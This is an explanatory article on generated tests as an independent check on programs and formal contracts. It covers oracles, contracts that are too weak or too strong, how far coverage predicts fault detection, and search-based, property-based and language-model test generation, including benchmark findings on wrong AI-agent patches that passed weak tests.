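# Automatically generated tests as an independent check on code and specifications

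## What is a generated test, and what can it check?

A software test consists of an input for a program and a way to judge the program's output. For a program that sorts lists, the input might be [3, 1, 2], and the program passes if it returns [1, 2, 3]. The developer who writes a program usually writes its tests as well. A generated test is one where software produced the input, the expected result, or both. That software may be a search tool that tries thousands of inputs, or a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Generated tests can act as a second check on work that has already passed a developer's own tests, whether that work is a program or a formal statement of what a program should do.

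### The oracle problem

A machine can produce a million lists of integers in seconds, but a test also needs a way to tell whether the program's output for each list is correct. Testers call this an oracle, a term that William Howden introduced in 1978. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the shortage of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for the field. Researchers had worked on generating inputs for nearly four decades, but none of their advances supplied a way to check the outputs.

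Their survey covers several ways to decide whether a program's output is correct. The output can be checked against a formal specification or an earlier version of the same program, though the earlier version's bugs may then be accepted as correct behaviour. Some failures, most obviously crashes, can be detected without knowing what the program should do, but a test that only checks for crashes will pass a sorting program that puts every list in the wrong order. When no automatic check is adequate, a person has to judge the output.

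Even a person may need to ask what the user wanted, because a description can fit more than one behavior. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, give the example of a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one 2, but the programmer wanted [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, concludes that the user is the only real oracle for whether a specification is correct, and that everything else is a proxy.

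Oracles also differ in how much of a program's state they check, so the same tests can reveal a fault with one oracle and miss it with another. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) describes a small program that should return, at each step, the input from the previous step, but a fault doubles the stored value. If a tester runs every possible one-step test with inputs from -49 to 50, an oracle that checks only the output misses the fault, because the doubled value has not yet reached the output. An oracle that also checks the stored value detects it. With a single random two-step test, the output-only oracle detects the fault with probability 0.99, missing it only when the first input is 0.

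### Contracts, and two ways to get one wrong

A contract is a pair of yes-or-no conditions that together state what a program must do. The precondition picks out the inputs that the program has to handle. The postcondition picks out the correct outputs for each of those inputs. Tony Hoare set out the logic in 1969, and Bertrand Meyer later brought it into software development under the name "contract". Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, illustrate it with findMax, a program that returns the largest element of a non-empty list of integers. In the programming language Python, the contract takes two short functions:

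```
def pre(a):
    return len(a) > 0

def post(result, a):
    return result in a and all(result >= x for x in a)
```

For a function that returns the maximum of a list, the precondition requires a non-empty list. The postcondition requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every element. These conditions don't specify how to find the maximum, but a test can use them to check any answer to any valid input, so a contract is a natural oracle for generated inputs.

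A contract is too weak if it accepts incorrect behavior and too strong if it rejects correct behavior. Prasetya and colleagues illustrate each fault with a postcondition for findMax, which should return the largest element of a list. The weak version requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, so it accepts 20 as the maximum of [5, 2, 10]. The strong version also requires the result to be in the list, but wrongly adds that it must not be negative, so it rejects -2 as the maximum of [-5, -2, -10].

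| Case | Correct postcondition | Membership omitted | Non-negative result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for [5, 2, 10] | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| -2 for [-5, -2, -10] | accepts | accepts | **rejects** |
| 20 for [5, 2, 10] | rejects | **accepts** | rejects |
| 5 for [5, 2, 10] | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The top two rows are positive tests, cases that a correct contract must accept. The bottom two are negative tests, cases that it must reject. A positive test can expose only a contract that is too strong, because the only possible mistake is to reject the case. A negative test can likewise expose only a contract that is too weak. As an extreme case, Endres and colleagues point to the postcondition "true", which holds for any output of any program, so it passes every positive test and is worthless. By the same logic, "false" passes every negative test. A contract can also be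 too strong and too weak at once, for instance if it omits the membership requirement and forbids negative results.

Preconditions need the same two kinds of test. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a program that takes a sorted array and a number k and returns the leftmost position of k, or -1 if k is absent. A precondition that requires strictly increasing values is too strong, since it rejects the valid array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. One that checks only the array's length is too weak, since it accepts the unsorted array [3, 2, 3]. A postcondition that leaves out the -1 case is too strong, since it rejects the correct result when k is absent. One that accepts any position holding k is too weak. For k = 20 in the first array, it would accept position 3 (counting from zero), although the leftmost 20 is at position 1.

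If a contract's postcondition is too weak, it lets a faulty program pass. A precondition that is too strong also hides faults, because it excludes inputs that the program should handle. If the precondition is too weak, the tests include inputs that the program was never required to handle, and Prasetya and colleagues note that testers then receive false bug reports.

### "Sound" and "complete"

Researchers often describe these errors with the words "sound" and "complete", but disagree on which is which. For Agarwal and colleagues, a sound contract accepts nothing wrong and a complete one accepts everything right. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) and *AuXSpec* (2026) follow the same usage, as do Barr and colleagues for oracles. Lahiri reverses the terms, so that a sound specification does not reject valid implementations and a complete one rejects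 incorrect ones. The findMax postcondition without membership is therefore "complete but unsound" in the first usage and "sound but incomplete" in Lahiri's.

The reversal comes from a different choice of what to treat as fixed. *SpecRL* (2026), which uses the terms as Lahiri does, treats the program as fixed and the specification as an approximation of it, so a sound specification covers everything the program can do. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) instead calls a postcondition "correct" if it passes all the tests and "complete" if it also rejects a set of deliberately broken programs. Readers have to check a paper's definition of "sound" to know which error its percentage of "sound" contracts measures.

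### When does a contract pass?

To judge a proposed contract by testing, an evaluator needs a reference solution, here a contract that the evaluator takes to be correct. Write pre\* and post\* for the reference, and pre and post for the proposal. The evaluator also needs two finite test suites: a set T₁ of inputs x, some valid and some not, and a set T₂ of pairs (o, x), where x is a valid input and o is a possible output, right or wrong. The rule that Prasetya and colleagues apply is agreement on every test:

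- accept pre if pre(x) = pre\*(x) for every x in T₁;
- accept post if post(o, x) = post\*(o, x) for every (o, x) in T₂.

One disagreement with a test is enough to reject a proposed postcondition. Its wording doesn't matter, since the same condition can be written in endless ways. But whether an incorrect postcondition passes depends on which tests the suite contains. The findMax postcondition that forbids negative results is wrong only on lists where every number is negative, so a suite without such a list accepts it. The version without the membership condition is wrong only when the output is larger than everything in the list. A suite could contain a thousand negative tests like the last row of the table, each with some other element of the list as the wrong answer, and still accept it. Accepting something incorrect, as in both examples, is a wrong acceptance, and rejecting something correct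 is a wrong rejection.

When the conditions are simple, an automatic prover can sometimes prove that the two contracts agree on every input, but no method can decide this for all conditions. For any program A, we can write a condition that runs A and then returns "true". This condition is equivalent to plain "true" exactly when A eventually stops. A tool that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no tool can do this for every program.

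Testing can show that two programs differ, but it generally can't show that they are equivalent. Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, call a test set reliable if a program that agrees with the correct program on the set must agree with it on every input. If the two programs differ, a single input on which they differ is a reliable set, but it is hard to know whether a given set is reliable. A tool can try inputs until the outputs diverge, but if a long search finds no difference, there may still be one among the untried inputs. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, had a weaker goal. They wanted a finite set of inputs that would be decisive for programs by a competent programmer who understood the task, and they assumed that such a program, if wrong, is close to right.

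The reference stands in for the user's intention. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* points out that no tool can check a formula against that intention, because only the user knows it. If the reference differs from what the user intended, a proposal that matches the reference everywhere is wrong too.

### Code, contracts and test suites on trial

Generated tests usually check code. The tester runs the code on an input, and an oracle checks the output. If a reference program exists, a new test can target behavior that differs between the two programs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) studies patches (changes to existing code) by AI agents. An auditor writes new tests for patches that have already passed the hidden tests, and a new test counts only if the agent's patch fails it and the reference patch passes it.

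A test of a contract supplies both an input and an output, and checks whether the contract accepts that output, so there is no need to run the program. The tests must include incorrect outputs as well as correct ones.

A test suite can also be on trial. One common measure is branch coverage, the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests execute. Another uses mutants, copies of a program with a small fault inserted on purpose. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite detects. The two measures can disagree even on a program as small as this one:

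```
def findMax(a):
    best = a[0]
    for x in a:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The single test [5, 2, 10], with expected result 10, reaches full branch coverage because the comparison comes out both true and false, and the loop both repeats and ends. The test detects a mutant that replaces ">" with "<", since that mutant returns 2. It misses a second mutant, which starts from 0 instead of the first element and still returns 10, so the mutation score is one out of two. Adding the test [-5, -2, -10] raises the score to two out of two, because the surviving mutant returns 0 instead of -2.

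Researchers can also use mutants to grade contracts. Endres and colleagues score a postcondition by the share of faulty programs it rejects on at least one test input. They had a language model write the faulty programs because they doubted that changing one operator at a time produces the mistakes people make. Staats and colleagues argue that a mutation score always grades the tests and the oracle together, since a mutant counts as detected only if an oracle reports a failure.

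### What "independent" could mean

A second check is most useful when it does not share the mistakes of the first. Using a different author for the tests helps, because one person's blind spot then does not shape both the work and its tests, but the new author can still rely on the same source of information. For example, if a tool runs a program on new inputs and records the outputs as the expected results, those results come entirely from the developer's code, including its faults. Timing also matters, because the author of a test written before the code cannot have copied the code's behaviour, while a test written afterwards can target a particular weakness. A held-out test is one that the author of the code or contract could not see or use while writing that code or contract. Endres and colleagues hid their tests in this way from the language models that wrote the postconditions.

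In practice, a test can have one of these kinds of independence without another. Agarwal and colleagues take some of their tests from "hacks" on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, where competitors design inputs to break solutions that have already passed the official tests. A hack is written after the solution, by a different person. But both people worked from the same problem statement, so they can both misread an ambiguous sentence in it.

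## Why do developers' tests accept wrong code and contracts?

### Tests written to confirm one solution

A developer who fixes a bug in an open-source project often submits the new code and its tests together in a pull request. By then the developer has a solution and wants to show that it works. The tests only have to accept that one solution, which even an empty test suite would do. Tests that distinguish right solutions from wrong ones are harder to write, because every wrong solution must fail at least one of them.

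The gap matters when the same tests are used to judge other solutions. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from Python projects, gives an AI agent a problem description and runs the tests from the original pull request on the agent's patch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated stronger tests for the benchmark and found many wrong patches that had passed the original tests.

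One of their examples, the task django-10973, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django starts the client program of the PostgreSQL database. Django should call a Python function, subprocess.run, and pass the user's password in an environment variable named PGPASSWORD. That function accepts only strings as environment variables, so the developer's patch converts the password to a string. Many AI agents left the conversion out:

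```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)    # developer's patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd         # agent's patch
```

The original test sets the password to 'secret' and checks that PGPASSWORD contains 'secret'. The developer's version converts the password to a string and the agent's version doesn't, but both pass because 'secret' is already a string. If the password is the integer 1234, the developer's version stores the string '1234', while the agent's version stores a number, which subprocess.run does not accept. 25 patches without the conversion passed the original test but failed a generated test that used non-string passwords. One of them came from the agent that led the benchmark at the time.

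The developer's patch handles integer passwords, but the developer's test never tries one. It uses a single string, which is enough to confirm that the password arrived. The task description does not mention integer passwords, so a lenient judge might call patches that fail on them incomplete rather than wrong.

Sometimes a change comes with no test at all. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to redo 212 small changes from eight projects written in C. They ran the projects' own tests where they could, and two PhD students inspected every patch. For FFmpeg, a program that processes audio and video, all 56 of the tested patches by OpenAI's GPT-4o passed. The inspectors judged only 10 of the model's 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches were wrong. In eight of the 75, the model had not changed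 the code. Chong and colleagues point to the missing tests, because if no test exercises a bug, the program passes with or without the fix. A newer model than GPT-4o would make fewer mistakes, but the same tests would still miss them.

### Testing what should work

People whose only task is to test a program also favour cases they expect to work, so the purpose of the tests can't be the whole explanation. Psychologists call this positive test bias. It is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for a belief rather than against it. "Positive" here means that the tester expects the case to work, not that a correct contract must accept it. A confirming test tries something that the program's description promises, such as finding the largest number in [5, 2, 10], while a challenging test tries something the description leaves out, such as a list that contains a word.

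In two experiments reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994), people with different levels of expertise tended to test only what the specification said the software should do. Greater expertise and fuller specifications only partly reduced this positive test bias. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005), a review first published in 1993, reported about four confirming tests for every challenging one. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one to test against and still showed the bias.

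In a further experiment, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (*Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, 1994) varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. Positive test bias appeared in every condition. They also had testers talk aloud while working, and found that the specification drove the testers' ideas about what to try. A case missing from the specification, such as an integer password, is therefore easy to miss.

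The "advanced" testers in the 1994 experiments were senior and graduate students in computer science, so the results may not apply to working developers. In *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, Causevic, Shukla and colleagues (2013) provide more direct evidence from volunteers employed at Infosys, an Indian software company. They randomly assigned the volunteers to write tests before the code, to write tests before the code with extra attention to challenging tests, or to write tests after the code. Challenging tests made up 29% of all the tests but revealed 71% of the defects found, about six times as many defects per test as the confirming tests. One likely reason is that the programmers had already made the described behaviour work, so most of the remaining defects lay outside it.

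The Infosys figures work out to about 2.4 confirming tests for each challenging one, which is less than four to one. The ratio in ordinary work could be higher, since one of the three groups used a method that called for challenging tests. The experiment supports the claim that professionals have the bias, but neither ratio is a reliable estimate for another company.

Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical Analyses of the Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias*, measured the bias with puzzles instead of software tests. In one puzzle, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other triples to discover the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tries only triples like 8, 10, 12 will never learn that the rule is broader. In another, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and participants must check the claim that every card with a D on one side has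 a 3 on the other. People who look for confirmation turn over D and 3, but they should turn over D and 7, because only a D paired with some other number can refute the claim.

The participants were 36 employees of a European telecommunications company and 28 graduate students in computer engineering. The students answered about 60% of the abstract card questions correctly, and the employees fewer than 20%. Within each group, more experienced participants did no better on these questions. Calikli and Bener attribute the students' advantage to training in logic, which suggests that years of programming alone do not remove the bias.

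The evidence that the puzzle scores predict software quality is weaker. Among 17 developers at the company, a statistical model based on the scores explained about 42% of the variation in the share of files with defects. But the model treated 124 overlapping groups of those 17 people as separate observations, so the figure is less certain than it looks. Testers who reported more bugs than average showed more confirmation bias, the opposite of what the theory predicts. More defects in the code they tested also reached customers. The company may have assigned them the most defective code, in which case bug counts are a poor measure of a tester's skill.

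Working conditions may matter too. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, interviewed twelve professional testers and concluded that experience encourages tests that try to make the code fail, while time pressure encourages tests that confirm it works. The finding about experience conflicts with the puzzle results, but the interviews recorded testers' beliefs about their work, whereas the puzzles measured reasoning outside work. All twelve belonged to dedicated testing teams, so the study does not cover developers who test their own code.

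### Full coverage can miss a wrong contract

Developers often use coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. This can mislead them when they test a contract, because coverage measures which parts of the program ran, not whether the tests checked each condition in the contract. For example, the first three test cases for findMax below execute every branch of the program but accept two wrong postconditions. One requires only that the result be in the list. The other adds to the correct postcondition that the maximum must occur exactly once.

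| Case | Correct postcondition | Only `result in a` | Correct, plus `a.count(result) == 1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for [5, 2, 10] | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| -2 for [-5, -2, -10] | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 7 for [7] | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 2 for [5, 2, 10] | rejects | **accepts** | rejects |
| 4 for [4, 4] | accepts | accepts | **rejects** |

The postcondition that requires only membership is too weak, and only a wrong answer, such as 2 for [5, 2, 10], can expose it. Ordinary program tests don't contain wrong answers, because their expected results are meant to be right. If a developer reuses these tests to check a contract, every case is a positive test, so a contract that is too weak will pass no matter how many cases there are.

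The postcondition that forbids repeated maximums is too strong. A positive test can expose it, but only with a list whose maximum repeats, such as [4, 4]. The program findMax has no separate branch for repeated values, so its coverage report won't show the developer that such a test is missing.

Measuring coverage of the contract itself would help with only one of these mistakes. It could show that the condition `a.count(result) == 1` was never false, but not that the weaker postcondition lacks a condition, because the missing condition has no code to cover. In practice, Prasetya and colleagues found that their hand-written tests accepted some wrong postconditions, even though the tests included wrong answers and executed every branch of the programs.

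Missing code causes the same problem in programs. In the Django task, the original test runs the line that sets the password, so that line counts as covered whether or not it includes the conversion to a string. Across the benchmark, Yu and colleagues' first set of generated tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not yet run raised the number to 198, while adding tests aimed at plausible wrong patches raised it to 251.

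### How well does coverage predict fault detection?

A test can't detect a fault in code that it never runs, so very low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is harder to interpret, because a larger test suite usually runs more code and also detects more faults. Coverage and fault detection can therefore rise together even if higher coverage makes no difference among suites of the same size, so studies need to compare suites of similar size.

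Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes compared the coverage of Java test suites with their effectiveness in 2014. With the number of tests held fixed, they found a low to moderate correlation between the two, according to the summary in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021). *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) quotes their conclusion: "High levels of coverage do not indicate that a test suite is effective." They also found that the type of coverage made little difference. Earlier work was more favourable to coverage. For example, Wong, Horgan, London and Mathur found that fault detection correlated more strongly with coverage than with the size of the suite.

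Later studies used real bugs, with mixed results. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reviews two by Kochhar and colleagues. In the first, coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one large system and strongly in another. In the second, coverage across 100 open-source Java projects had no significant correlation with the number of bugs reported after release. Bug reports also depend on how many people use a project and how carefully they report problems, so this result is weak evidence about the tests themselves.

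The same caution applies to *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019), which compared coverage with defects in 680 data points. Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects, but statement coverage explained only 2.9% of the variation in defects and branch coverage 3.6%.

The problem is clearer in test suites written by language models, because they often reach almost complete coverage. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that mutation score had a correlation of only 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage. This is partly because nearly every suite has coverage close to 100%, so coverage varies too little to correlate strongly with anything. But a developer who has reached 100% still can't use coverage to tell a good suite from a poor one. Longer suites tended to have lower mutation scores, with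 a correlation of -0.39 between the number of lines and the score.

A language model whose test suites have high average coverage tends to find more bugs, but coverage is a much weaker guide to whether one particular suite will find them. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), all correlations between coverage and the detection of real bugs were below 0.5 when the results were pooled, but moderate to strong when each model's results were averaged.

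Another approach is to measure how much of the task description the tests cover. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) found that higher coverage predicted better fault detection on two sets of programming problems, even after allowing for the number of tests. Because the measure does not depend on the code, it can in principle reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot. With three tests, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by only 7 to 9 percentage points. With more tests, the gain disappeared because detection was already high.

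### One misreading in the code, tests and reference

Even a varied test suite with challenging cases can accept wrong work if its author has misunderstood the task. One task that Prasetya and colleagues wrote asks for the string with the longest "stutter", which the description defines as a run of at least two of the same letter. Its example gives "hiii!" as the answer for ["hiii!", "woorld"]. Someone who reads "letter" as "character" gets the same answer, so the example does not reveal the mistake. But for ["a111", "woorld"], the correct answer is "woorld", and that reader would expect "a111".

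If one person makes this mistake and writes the program, the tests and the reference contract, all three will handle "a111" in the same wrong way. More tests from the same person would repeat the error, and even full coverage would not reveal it. Here, three of the benchmark's tests checked that only repeated letters count, and two language models that had missed the distinction failed them. Prasetya and colleagues note that a human programmer might miss it too.

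Reference code can also contradict its own description. In jansson, a C library for the JSON data format, one function is described as returning 0 if its input is not a JSON object. Chong and colleagues found that the developer's code returns -1 instead. The function's return type cannot hold negative numbers, so the caller receives a very large positive number. This version passed the project's tests. All three language models wrote code that returns 0, as described, although it failed to compile for other reasons. A test that used the developer's code as the reference would reject the described behaviour.

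### What developers know and a generator may not

A second author can avoid the developer's misreading, but may lack the developer's knowledge. The developer may know what users asked for, which inputs occur in practice and which old behaviour other programs rely on, even if none of this appears in the description. When a description allows two readings, as with the function that removes duplicates from a list, a tool given only the text has to guess which one the user wanted.

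The Django example depends on such knowledge. The test with a non-string password exposed 25 wrong patches, but Yu and colleagues had given their test generator the developer's patch, which already converted the password to a string. The developer's own test didn't check this requirement. Yu and colleagues list the need for a reference patch as a limitation of their method.

People can also write good challenging tests. Infosys employees wrote the 29% of tests that revealed most of the defects, but they wrote too few tests of this kind.

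Developers' existing tests are also good at catching changes that break a project's current behaviour. When Chong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add support for escaped backslashes to packcc, a parser generator, the model also deleted the code for three unrelated cases. The patch failed the project's test suite.

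## How are test inputs and deliberately wrong outputs generated?

A tool needs input lists to test a program such as findMax. To test a contract for findMax, it also needs outputs for those lists, including some wrong ones. Several kinds of algorithm can generate the inputs, and they differ mainly in how much they use the program's code, types or description. The wrong outputs usually come from faulty copies of a correct program.

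### Random inputs

The simplest generator picks random values of the right type. It is fast and doesn't need the program's code, but it rarely satisfies a narrow condition. If a branch runs only when a 32-bit integer equals 73519, each random try has about one chance in 4.3 billion of reaching it.

Object-oriented programs are harder, because a test may have to build several objects through a sequence of method calls before it can call the method of interest. Many random sequences crash early or rebuild the same objects. Pacheco, Lahiri and colleagues (2007), in *Feedback-directed Random Test Generation*, reduced this waste by running each sequence as soon as it is built. Their tool, Randoop, repeats these steps:

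1. Pick a method at random, and pick its arguments from values that earlier sequences produced.
2. Run the new sequence.
3. Discard it if its objects equal those of an earlier sequence, or if it raises an exception that suggests a bad argument.
4. If the run breaks a general rule, shorten the sequence and output it as a failing test. Otherwise, keep it as material for later sequences.

The general rules apply to any program. For example, every object must equal itself, but Randoop used Java's standard library to build a set that did not equal itself. Randoop found many errors in 14 widely used Java and .NET libraries totaling 780,000 lines of code. A model checker, which explores a program's states systematically, ran out of resources on such libraries and found no errors. But general rules are a weak oracle. A version of findMax that returns the minimum, for example, breaks none of them.

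### Search towards uncovered branches

Search-based tools measure how close each test came to reaching a branch and build new tests from the closest ones. If a branch runs only when the input is 73519, an input of 73520 ranks above -4,000,000, whereas in random generation both count as the same failure. The best-known search-based tools are EvoSuite for Java and Pynguin for Python.

Lukasczyk, Kroiß and Fraser (2020), in *Automated Unit Test Generation for Python*, define the score that Pynguin's first version used. It starts from a branch distance, which is 0 if a condition is true and otherwise estimates how far the condition is from being true:

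| Condition | Distance when the condition is false |
|---|---|
| `a == b`, for numbers | `abs(a - b)` |
| `a == b`, for strings | number of single-character edits that turn a into b |
| `a < b`, for numbers | `a - b + k`, where k is a positive constant |
| `a in b` | `k` |

A large distance on one branch could swamp all the others, so the tool rescales each distance x to ν(x) = x / (x + 1), which is always below 1. The fitness of a test suite T is then

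f(T) = (number of functions and other code units that T never runs) + Σ d(b, T),

with the sum over all branches b. The term d(b, T) is 0 if the suite takes the branch. If the suite has evaluated the condition at least twice without taking the branch, the term is ν of the smallest distance reached. In all other cases it is 1. The condition has to run twice because a single run can take only one of its two branches. The search tries to lower f, which reaches 0 when the suite covers everything.

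*Pynguin* (Lukasczyk and Fraser, 2022) presents a function that classifies a triangle by the lengths of its sides. One generated test uses the sides -163, 484 and 77. The first two sides differ by 647, so the condition that they are equal has a distance of 647, which is rescaled to 647/648, or about 0.998. If a random change turns 484 into -160, the distance drops to 3 and the rescaled value to 0.75. The search prefers the second test because its distance is smaller, even though no triangle has negative sides. For a condition such as `a in b`, every false case has the same distance, so the search has no more guidance than random generation.

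New tests come from two operations. Crossover exchanges tests between two suites. Mutation removes, changes or inserts a statement in a test. (This is a change to a test, whereas a mutant is a changed copy of the program.)

A branch inside nested conditions needs a second measure, because a test may never reach the branch's own condition. *Basic Block Coverage for Search-based Unit Testing and Crash Reproduction* (Derakhshanfar, Devroey and Zaidman, 2022) explains the usual one, the approach level, which counts the enclosing conditions that remain between the point where the test left the path to its target and the target itself. In the paper's example, the target line is inside a loop and two "if" statements, so a test that reaches the loop but never enters it has an approach level of 2. The score is the approach level plus the rescaled branch distance at the condition where the test left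 the path. Since the rescaled distance is below 1, a test that gets one condition deeper always scores better.

The default algorithm in both tools is DynaMOSA. Earlier versions gave each suite one total score, so progress on one branch could hide a loss on another. DynaMOSA scores every test separately on every branch it is currently targeting. Grano, Laaber and colleagues (2019), in *Testing with Fewer Resources*, describe the procedure, which in outline is:

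1. Create random tests, and target only the branches that do not depend on another condition.
2. Run the tests. Store any test that covers a new branch in an archive. If two tests cover the same branch, keep the shorter.
3. When a test covers a branch, add the branches directly inside it to the targets.
4. Select the tests that come closest to each target, along with some varied ones, then recombine and mutate them. Return to step 2 until the time runs out or no branch is left.

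The archive becomes the final test suite. On 118 Python modules with ten minutes per run, Lukasczyk and Fraser measured mean branch coverage of 68.0% for DynaMOSA and 63.6% for random generation. The difference is small, probably because random values satisfy most conditions in ordinary code.

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that search-based test generation has trouble with inputs that need a special format, such as a valid IP address, and with objects that need a precise sequence of calls. Search also has trouble when a test crashes between two conditions, because neither branch distance nor approach level measures how far the test got. Derakhshanfar and colleagues added a measure of this progress, which raised DynaMOSA's mean branch coverage on 219 Java classes from 74.5% to 76.1%.

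Without type annotations, a test generator can produce tests that run but make no sense. For example, Pynguin may call the triangle function with the same list of words for all three sides. The function returns "Equilateral triangle", and the test counts towards coverage.

A search for coverage produces test inputs but not the correct outputs for them. EvoSuite adds assertions that, according to its website, summarise the program's current behaviour. Pynguin runs its tests on the original program and on mutants, and wherever a value differs, it asserts the original's value. These tests can detect later changes to a program, but not the faults it already has. Someone testing a contract can avoid this problem by using only the generated inputs and judging the outputs by other means.

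### Properties and shrinking

Property-based testing checks generated inputs against a condition that every correct output must satisfy. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python. The programmer writes an input generator and a property, and for findMax both can come straight from the contract:

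```
@given(lists(integers(), min_size=1))
def test_findMax(a):
    result = findMax(a)
    assert result in a and all(result >= x for x in a)
```

The first line produces non-empty lists, as the precondition requires, and the last line is the postcondition. Hypothesis draws hundreds of lists or more and looks for one that makes the assertion fail. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) notes that nobody can write a program that merely fits the test cases, because Hypothesis creates the lists at run time.

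A random failing input is often long and hard to read, so the tool shrinks it by looking for a simpler input that fails in the same way. Suppose findMax wrongly starts from 0 instead of the first element. The first failure might be [-371, -4, -9026], for which the program returns 0. Shrinking can reduce this to [-1], which makes the mistake easy to see.

Shrinking can also break the precondition. Suppose a program searches a sorted array and fails on [3, 8, 9]. A tool that simplifies the numbers one by one might try [3, 8, 0], which is no longer sorted, and report a failure that doesn't matter. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (2026) describes this as a common problem with shrinkers based only on the input's type. Hypothesis avoids it by simplifying the random choices behind the input and running the generator again. If the generator sorts every array, the shrunken arrays are sorted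 too. However, according to *Compositional Generator Equivalence (Extended Version)* (2026), QuickCheck's original approach can often find much smaller inputs, and Hypothesis gives the programmer no control over shrinking.

Property-based testing can work without the right answer for each input, but it needs a property strong enough to catch faulty programs. The generator matters just as much, because one that produced only positive numbers would never expose the version of findMax that starts from 0.

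### Changing known inputs and solving for new ones

Another method takes inputs that already work, called seeds, and changes them according to their type. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method when the existing inputs for a programming problem do not reveal enough wrong outputs. The tool picks a seed at random and rotates through five kinds of change: random changes, small ones such as adding 1 to an integer, large ones of 5 to 10, adding elements to a collection, and removing them. From [5, 2, 10] it could produce [6, 2, 10], [5, 2, 10, 4] or [5, 2].

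Changing seed inputs works well when most random inputs would be meaningless, because a changed seed keeps most of the original's structure. But the results stay close to the seeds, so a case unlike any of them may never appear. A change can also make an input invalid. For example, removing the only element of [7] leaves an empty list, which findMax does not have to handle.

Symbolic execution calculates inputs instead of guessing them. It runs the program with symbols in place of values and collects the conditions along each path. For findMax on a two-element list [p, q], one path requires q > p, and a solver can find p = 0 and q = 1. It can reach the branch that needs 73519 just as easily, because that number appears in the condition. The difficulty is that there can be too many paths to explore. Each element after the first may or may not be a new maximum, so a list of n elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹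 paths through findMax, which is more than a million for 21 elements. Concolic execution combines symbolic runs with ordinary ones to choose which paths to explore, but Chu and colleagues note that it does not fully solve this problem.

These methods can also be combined. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected inputs for Java methods from EvoSuite, from boundary values such as the largest integer, and from a search that kept an input only if it detected a new mutant. It then chose five tests per method. On a benchmark of 120 methods, these tests covered 98.7% of branches and detected 89.1% of mutants. The benchmark's own examples covered nearly as many branches (96.7%) but detected fewer mutants (81.3%).

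### Language models as test writers

A language model can use information that a coverage search doesn't, such as the task description, variable names and the project's other tests. It can use these to guess that a string should be an IP address, or to write the setup code for a complicated object. It can also write the expected result from the description instead of copying it from the program. According to Chu and colleagues' survey of 178 publications, common failures are tests that don't compile, calls to functions that don't exist, and wrong assertions.

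*Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two approaches on libraries that process human language. EvoSuite reached a median branch coverage of 53.3% and a median mutation score of 58.0%. A language model alone reached 32.6% and 38.3%, while a tool that combined a model with search reached 68.6% and 63.0%. How much the model helped therefore depended heavily on the tool that used it, and a stronger model could change the comparison.

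A model is unlikely to write a large test input correctly by hand, but it can write a program that generates one. For example, one programming problem asks for the first and last position of a number in a sorted array of up to 100,000 elements. A few lines of code can generate and sort such an array. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) therefore had a model write a generator program for each of its 1,006 problems, to produce both random inputs and inputs designed to cause trouble.

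The generator could be wrong and produce unsorted arrays. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues used the problem's precondition as the generator's postcondition and required a machine-checked proof that the generator satisfies it. Every input is then valid if the precondition is right. The proof doesn't guarantee that the inputs vary, because a generator that always returned the same sorted array would also satisfy the postcondition. The suites averaged 246 positive tests per problem and ran 99.6% of the lines in the reference programs.

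### Wrong outputs from faulty programs

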